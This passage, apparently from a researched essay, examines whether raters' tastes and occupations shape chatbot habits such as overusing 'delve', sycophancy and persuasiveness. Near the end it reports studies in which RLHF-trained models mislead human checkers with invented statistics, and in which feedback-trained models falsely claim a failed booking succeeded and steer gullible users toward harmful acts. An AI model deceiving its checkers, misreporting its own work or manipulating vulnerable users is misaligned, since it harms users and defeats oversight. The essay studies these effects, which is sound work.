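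The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preferences without a separate reward model. It therefore tests how ratings affect the chatbot's behavior, but not the reward model's part in that process. It also does not show that occupations would differ as much as these groups did.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining votes. Keeping every rating, even when raters disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority votes, probably because majority voting discarded the objection when only one rater in three found an answer toxic. Majority voting would discard a professional's objection in the same way if the other raters saw nothing wrong. In the worked example, it strengthened the minority's taste instead, because the other raters had no preference.

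In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven finished reward models to score possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then measured how closely the scores matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst match, was mostly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

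A reward model can resemble a group that had no part in its training, either because other people share the group's opinions or because the model learned those opinions from text. A resemblance to Southerners is therefore poor evidence that Southerners rated the answers, and a chatbot's caution would be equally poor evidence that lawyers had trained it.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to studying occupation. It measured how often nine reward models agreed with the choices of more than 1,500 people in PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When people were grouped by employment status, which records whether they work but not what they do, the gaps in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups were 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The gaps were 7.8 to 16.1 points for religion and 2.7 to 8.1 for location. Small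 groups can produce large gaps by chance, so the figures for religion may be exaggerated.

### Whether raters' English gave ChatGPT "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, people noticed that it used "delve" far more than most writers do. In 2024 the Guardian's Alex Hern suggested that the habit came from raters. Companies hire many raters in African countries, "delve" may be more common in Nigerian English, and the raters may have rewarded prose that sounded right to them. If he is right, the preference came from the raters' personal background rather than their occupation, but it reached the chatbot the same way an occupational norm would.

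Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of biomedical papers for words that suddenly became popular between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in the published abstracts, and appeared 183 times per million in ChatGPT's.

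They then looked for the words in collections of English from different countries and found that they weren't especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most of these collections have about a million words each, and "delve" occurs between one and four times per million words in the larger collections of ordinary text that they examined. If writers in one country used it twice as often, the difference would be hard to detect.

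An experiment with 201 people in India was also inconclusive. They chose between two AI-written abstracts of the same paper, one of which contained several of the 21 words. Overall they showed no clear preference. When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve," they tended to pick the other one, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

The second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Both versions continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 84 times as often and the verb "underscore" 29 times as often. Of 32 words that other researchers had linked to AI, 28 were more common in the later version. The added training clearly changed the vocabulary, but it includes imitation of example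 answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from preferences.

To find out whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. The participants chose between abstracts of equal length, one with many of the words the later Llama favored and one with few. They chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. The test did not include "delve" because the researchers had removed every abstract that contained one of the original 21 words.

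That preference is less certain than the main test makes it appear, because the test treated 4,039 choices as independent although each participant made up to 20 of them. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested its estimate of 52.4 percent against zero instead of 50 percent. A rough calculation from their figures gives a margin of error from about 49 to 55 percent, which includes the 50 percent that would mean no preference.

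Even if this preference is real, it would take strong training to produce the change in vocabulary. A win rate of 52.4 percent means a score gap of about 0.10. If "nuanced" alone accounted for that gap, making the word 84 times as common would take a tilt strength of about 46. Yet when the abstracts with more of the favored words included "nuanced," participants chose them only 46.6 percent of the time. So participants, if anything, disliked the word whose use increased most. They may have turned against it after seeing it too often in AI text.

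The study also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that a preference for these words is regional. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself would explain it. Raters who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may take certain words as a sign of quality. That would be an effect of the job, and raters from any country might show it.

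Later papers sometimes present the finding as firmer than it was. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward concluded that preference training was the most likely origin of words such as "delve." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of the habit of correcting a statement for emphasis, says more accurately that they left the question open. The two studies make it likely that training after pretraining increased the use of these words, but they do not establish that raters' regional English was the reason.

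### The objection that pretraining supplies the taste

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may favor catchy openings even before it is trained on any ratings. *Artificial Epanorthosis* makes a similar argument about emphatic self-correction, which it traces partly to web copywriting. Copywriters' habits could therefore reach a chatbot even if no copywriter had ever rated it. The paper considers human ratings the more important source, but it doesn't compare models before and after preference training, which could settle the matter.

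Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for the objection in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and used each one to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love," and the Llama version to "Freedom."

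Across all ten reward models, those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, while those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement. Among the ten best-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models had 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training.

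They also trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. Two companies that start from different base models could hire the same raters, give them the same instructions and still end up with models that reward different things.

This evidence shows that a reward model's preferences don't necessarily reflect its raters' tastes. Raters may still have an influence that the experiments couldn't detect, because they held the preference data constant to isolate the effect of pretraining. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers attributed just over a quarter of the differences in how reward models rank words to the choice of base model. Preference data and the rest of the training could account for the remainder.

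Comparisons between models with the same starting model suggest that preference data matters. Li and colleagues compared two reward models built on Mistral 7B with different preference data. The gap between the best- and worst-matched religious groups was 14.9 percentage points in one and 9.9 in the other. Ali and colleagues also used the same starting models when they trained a separate chatbot for each group of raters, so pretraining can't explain the differences between those chatbots.

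Some habits are also rare in models that have only been through pretraining. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a sentence pattern that chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Ten of twelve smaller open models used it less than 0.5 times. But some of the twelve had been through preference training, so such training doesn't always produce the habit. The commercial models may differ from the open ones in their raters, their training text or their use of AI-written examples.

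In newer models, it is becoming harder to tell whether a preference for certain words comes from raters or from pretraining data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts in which the use of "delve" and similar words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. A model trained on recent speech and writing may learn these words from people who got them from ChatGPT. If raters did favor the words in 2022, their taste could now reach new models through pretraining.

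The covariance theorem shows how the effects of pretraining and raters' tastes combine. Pretraining largely determines how often the policy shows a trait before RLHF, and the raters help determine whether the trait earns a higher score. With the worked example's gap of 0.28 and tilt strength of 5, a policy that uses catchy openings in 5 percent of its answers before RLHF uses them in about 17 percent afterward, while one that starts at 40 percent ends up at about 73 percent. The raters' taste multiplies the odds of a catchy opening by the same amount in both cases, but someone who saw only the finished chatbots would probably conclude that more of the second one's raters were copywriters.

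## Agreement with the user: how much of it comes from raters

A chatbot's sycophancy might also come from its raters' work experience. One that keeps telling users they are right sounds like someone whose job is to keep customers happy. Call-center agents, hotel receptionists and account managers often learn to reassure clients before correcting them, because a bonus or the next contract depends on the client's satisfaction. A former receptionist who now rates answers might still prefer the one that takes the user's side, even though she no longer has guests to please. If enough raters did the same, the chatbot could learn to side with users too.

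This service-work hypothesis is one version of the fourth premise, that raters' occupational norms help explain known chatbot habits. It predicts that people who have worked in service jobs choose the agreeable answer more often than similar people who haven't, especially when the user is wrong. A fair comparison must control for personality, because agreeable people may be more likely to take those jobs.

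Some client work teaches people to disagree with clients. An accountant who accepts every deduction a client hopes for will soon get that client into trouble, doctors and lawyers regularly have to deliver bad news, and a waiter has to correct a guest who wrongly thinks the sauce has no nuts. The hypothesis also competes with simpler explanations, such as that people in any job may like to hear that they are right.

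### What raters preferred in Anthropic's data

Much of the case against human ratings goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these comparisons:

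P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The method was Bayesian, meaning it started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, then revised that assumption using the data. The finished model predicted 71.3 percent of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection.

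Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that differed from another only in agreeing with the user would be chosen at most about 56 percent of the time. That corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, slightly less than the gap for catchy openings in the worked example.

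However, the feature covers more than sycophancy. If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer that suggests lentils matches the user's preferences better than one that suggests chicken, and any sensible rater would choose it.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write two replies to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed as persuasively as possible. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They were judging somebody else's mistake, so they had no belief of their own to defend. The pattern looks more like a lack of expertise than deference to the user, since deferential raters should have favored agreement on the easy misconceptions too.

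Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on a mixture of human and AI judgments, and optimizing against it had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became rarer. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

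### Agreement that the user deserves

Three years later, researchers at Meta studied the same kind of data with a stricter definition of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, so confirming a true statement doesn't count. The term covers validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

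The researchers used a language model to apply the definition to tens of thousands of answers. The model first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then gives the chatbot's answer an agreeability score on a seven-step scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It separately flags inappropriate agreement, where a claim needed correcting and the answer didn't challenge it. The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 examples, and the verdict of five experts on 93 percent of 99 others.

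The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF and two other collections. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. They kept only conversations where the user made at least one claim.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable, % | Less agreeable, % | Margin, points | Equally agreeable, % | Pairs |
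|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | 69.8 | 32,891 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | 51.8 | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | 39.6 | 18,060 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It depends heavily on ties, the pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. With ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment.

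Much of this preference was for justified agreement. Preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, but only by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Chatbot Arena voters therefore showed a stronger dislike of unjustified contradiction than liking for flattery.

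A reward model could still learn to overvalue agreement even if raters choose sensibly. If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with them will usually win for good reasons, and the model may learn to score agreement higher in general. It would then also score agreement higher when the user is wrong, although hardly any rater had shown that preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the comparisons to test it.

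The grader's judgments of real conversations are less certain than its test results suggest. When three language models graded the same answers, the share flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 31 to 42 percent. The overall preference for agreeable answers appeared with all three.

### Whose place the rater takes

The datasets differ most when users make moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considers invalid. In these cases, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

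Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocols put raters in different roles. Chatbot Arena voters ask their own questions and may simply choose the answers they like. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, so its raters may have thought more explicitly about values.

If that is right, whether raters apply the norms of their former occupations depends partly on the protocol. A former receptionist who rates an answer as if she had asked the question is in the guest's position, where her training in pleasing guests is of little use. If the company instead asks whether the chatbot served the customer well, she can draw on that training to judge the answer. If it asks her to check the answer for errors, she may disregard how the customer would feel about it. The same person could therefore produce three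 different sets of preference data. A researcher who compared receptionists in one dataset with editors in another could easily attribute a difference to occupation when it came from the instructions.

The contrast doesn't prove that roles are responsible, because the datasets also contain different people, questions and answers. Language probably doesn't explain Community Alignment's small overall margin, since the margin was only 0.7 points among the English conversations. But the contrast reverses when users made invalid claims and were open to correction, where the margin was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category that small a margin of 2 or 4 points could easily be chance. The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena is too large to be chance.

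A direct test would show all raters the same pairs of responses and randomly assign them to imagine being the user or to act as reviewers. If the first group preferred agreement and the second preferred correction, the role would explain the difference, whatever jobs the raters had held.

### Ordinary users also like agreement

People can prefer a chatbot that takes their side even without a background in service. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

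Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9 to 15 percent higher. In the live conversations, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. It made them more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends. No trait the researchers examined, including demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI, significantly changed how much people preferred or trusted the supportive replies.

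People who only imagined being the user also preferred agreement, and this is close to what Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to do. A rating pool with no former receptionists could therefore still favor agreement.

These experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery in particular, because they had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live conversations, according to the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have been reacting against the scolding. A tactful correction, which a good adviser would offer, might have done better.

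The researchers also measured how often chatbots side with users without being told to. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), describes behavior that sounds a lot like customer service. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face," the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that someone wants to keep up in front of others. When answering requests for personal advice, chatbots offered emotional reassurance in 76 percent of cases and used indirect, hedging language in 87 percent, compared with 22 and 20 percent for human answers.

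The resemblance is weak evidence about raters. The human answers came from existing collections of online advice, whose writers were not trying to keep customers. A better comparison would include replies from call-center staff. If the staff reassured and hedged as often as the chatbots did, that would give the service-work hypothesis some support, although the chatbots could still have learned this style from customer-service text in pretraining.

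### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot involved users rather than raters. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check."

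A simple calculation shows how that can happen without any change in the primary signal itself. Suppose it scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while users' thumbs put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

If the weights shift to 60 and 40 percent, it moves 0.2 points ahead:

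0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

The company decides how much weight each signal gets, and in this example that decision alone determines whether training makes flattery more common.

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own questions, without guidelines or a reviewer. Paid raters follow instructions, and OpenAI has more recently instructed its raters to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. OpenAI did not explain what its primary reward signal consisted of in April 2025. If it included paid raters' judgments, they may have been restraining the flattery that users' clicks encouraged, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

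OpenAI overruled some professional judgment when it released a model update. Before the release, some of its in-house testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

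OpenAI named several possible causes but did not publish measurements of their individual effects. It had also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations, which it said could worsen sycophancy in some cases. The episode is good evidence that user feedback can be a source of sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of that update's behavior came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

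### Rubrics and user profiles

A chatbot can also learn to agree with users from a written standard that an AI judge applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from another language model. For each prompt, the small model wrote several answers, and training made those with above-average grades more likely.

The researchers started from a list of 3,602 values that chatbots express in conversation and picked 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

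Each value had one rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rubrics emphasizing a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases, compared with 36.93 percent for models trained on the opposite rubrics. This gap had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 5.98 points.

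Part of that difference came from the opposite rubrics, which discouraged agreement. Compared with a neutral rubric, emphasizing the values added only about 2 points. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows what a badly worded rubric can do but doesn't measure how common such rubrics are.

No human rater compared answers during this training, so it offers a rival explanation to the service-work hypothesis. But service norms could still influence the training through rubrics that people write. A former call-center manager who writes "makes the customer feel heard" may mean that the chatbot should listen before it corrects the customer. A judge that applies those words to thousands of answers may give full marks to answers that never correct the customer.

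Agreement can increase even after training has ended. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that called for a careful answer. In one message, a student has built a college application essay around a doubtful statistic and must submit it in three days. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference.

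The effect was positive for every model but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Raters can't have caused the increase within any one model, because the model was the same with and without the profile. They could have contributed to the differences between models, along with everything else the developers did differently. The invented users revealed their opinions more plainly than most real people do, and the researchers think the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

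### Sycophancy before anyone compares answers

If raters' choices were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when trained on those choices. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it took the user's side on matters of opinion, and how often it protected the user's self-image.

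The table gives the sycophancy rate, in percent, for the base model, after training on example answers, and after training on preferences.

| Test | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
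| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Shares the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Shares the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. The kind of sycophancy most like customer service, protecting the user's self-image, had already risen by 27 to 35 points before preference training.

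Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers rather than preferences. Within the preference data, however, the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so preferences still pushed toward agreement on average.

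These results greatly weaken the claim that ratings are the main cause, at least for models like these. But the models are small, and their developers trained them directly on preferences. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model might have had a stronger effect. Larger chatbots also wrote many of the example answers used in training. If human ratings had made those chatbots sycophantic, the smaller models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them, and the raters' influence would show up at that stage instead of in preference training.

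People can also write example answers, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. A former receptionist who writes a model reply to an angry user may put in more deference than she would reward when choosing between two answers. Her past job would then affect the chatbot through the examples she wrote rather than through a reward model.

### How much room is left for service work

None of these studies tests the service-work hypothesis directly. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not group raters by occupation in their analyses of preference data, and Cheng and colleagues do not include jobs among the participant traits they examined. The figures for HH-RLHF do, however, limit how much the hypothesis could explain in that dataset.

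In that collection, people chose the more agreeable of two answers 59 percent of the time. Suppose that people without a service background chose each answer half the time. To account for the whole preference, former service workers would need to have made at least 18 percent of the comparisons, even if they always chose the agreeable answer. If they made 40 percent of the comparisons, they would need to have chosen it 72 percent of the time.

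However, other people probably favored agreement too. Chatbot Arena's voters, who weren't hired for their experience, also chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. The two collections contain different questions and answers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, the match makes an ordinary liking for agreement, much of it deserved, a better explanation for the preference than a norm from one kind of work.

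Raters' occupations could add a smaller effect. If former service workers made a fifth of the comparisons and chose the agreeable answer 69 percent of the time, the overall rate would rise from 59 to 61 percent, and the score gap from 0.36 to 0.45. At a tilt strength of 5, the extra gap would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by about 1.5. An effect of that size would matter to users, but nobody could detect it from the overall rate alone.

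To test whether service work leads raters to favor agreement, researchers would have to compare service workers with other people of similar personality, using errors that all of them can recognize. They would also have to vary the role raters take when judging. If the service workers favored agreement only when judging how well the chatbot had served a customer, that would point to a norm of the job. If they favored it just as much when judging as the user, they may just be agreeable people.

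## Persuasion and engagement: raters' craft or the company's target

A chatbot can win people over without agreeing with them. It can argue a case so well that they accept it, or hold their attention longer than their question requires. Copywriters, lawyers, debaters and social-media writers do these things for a living, so they are the obvious suspects when a chatbot does them too. But such a chatbot could come about in three ways:

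- **Raters' craft.** Raters admire a well-made case or a gripping text and reward it, as the copywriter rewards an attention-catching opening.
- **Persuaded raters.** Raters want the correct answer but choose a wrong one because its argument convinces them.
- **The company's target.** The company trains the chatbot on how far it changes people's minds or how long they stay.

Only the first way, rewarding craft, involves an occupational norm. Showing raters an answer key could distinguish it from the second, being persuaded. If a debater working as a rater drops a well-argued wrong answer once she sees the key, she had been persuaded. If she still picks it, she is rewarding craft. The third way doesn't require a rater.

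### Wrong answers that convince the people checking them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) presented evidence that RLHF teaches models to convince raters of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, they had people check a model's work before and after this training. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

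The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to check the answers about stories. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the story but had only three minutes, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience checked the programs and had ten minutes for each.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

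| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF, % | Wrong answers approved after RLHF, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The model's answers hardly became more accurate in any of the three versions. After training, the model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics that one checker cited as a reason to agree. The checkers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change.

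Even taken at face value, these results are little evidence about occupational norms. The checkers had a financial reason to find the truth, so their approval seems to have been a mistake rather than admiration for a good argument. They also judged only the finished models, and their verdicts didn't train the reward models. Many of them worked with text for a living, but the study had no comparison group to show whether editors are easier or harder to mislead than other people.

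### The bugs behind the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the training with stories, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. They went through the original code and found two serious problems.

The stories average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the code cut each one to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that answered correctly whenever it could and guessed otherwise would have been right only about 57 percent of the time. The original model was already right about 52 percent of the time, so it had little room to improve by answering correctly.

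The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before it answered. The reward and accuracy now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49 to 72 percent. In the original, accuracy had ended at about 50 percent.

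They also repeated the cuts to the text but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the lost learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in their rerun of the original. That decline must have depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers had prompted it.

Wen and colleagues told the re-examiners that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check everything. Raters who get too little time may judge an argument without opening its source. But the original paper doesn't mention this design choice, and a rater with three minutes and the story can still check far more than a reward model that never receives the story.

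The re-examination is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human checkers. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, though they found that the original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that misled the checkers. The programming result is therefore doubtful, but nobody has refuted it.

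The people in the study did approve more wrong answers after RLHF, and a reward model that can't check facts can train a chatbot to sound right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF, in which the models have the text they need, produces effects as large as those in the table.

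Occupational norms may matter here mainly as a defense against misleading arguments. An argument with invented statistics wins only if nobody checks them, and journalists learn to check. A pool of raters with more journalists and more time might therefore produce a less misleading chatbot.

### Chatbots that learn from what users do

A company that wants to hold people's attention can measure it directly. Chai Research did this early on with an app that offered chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a reward model trained on users' behavior instead of comparisons by paid raters. They considered such comparisons slow and expensive, and thought raters would find it hard to judge how engaging a reply was.

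In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting and as bad if the conversation soon ended. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one. Chai then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of four replies, without training the chatbot further.

Chai tested the reward models on groups of new users for 30 days, alongside a group whose chatbot had no reward model. The table gives the changes relative to that group.

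| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length, % | Users returning on day 30, % |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

Evidently, a reply that prolongs a conversation doesn't always bring the user back. In other tests, with more data and different settings, conversations became up to 70 percent longer. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the longer conversations were good for anyone.

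They also trained reward models on the stars that users gave to individual replies. These models lengthened conversations by only 1 to 10 percent. People may not give high ratings to the same things that keep them chatting. However, the app asked for stars on only 5 percent of replies, so the smaller effect may come partly from having less data.

Professional writing influenced Chai's chatbot through its training data, not through ratings. Before adding the reward model, the researchers trained the chatbot on novels, screenplays and other literature because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

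Training directly on user feedback can do more than lengthen conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Carroll later advised the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' paper.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When users gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, it learned to encourage them to act on those temptations.

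The therapist learned to do this even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it. It identified those users by cues such as a description of the user as gullible, and gave everyone else proper advice. In an online summary under the same title, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, 2 percent would be millions of people.

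Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapist chatbot, even at up to 75 percent of the training examples. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but started talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

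The researchers had instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how often real people give it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that real feedback can also make a chatbot behave worse.

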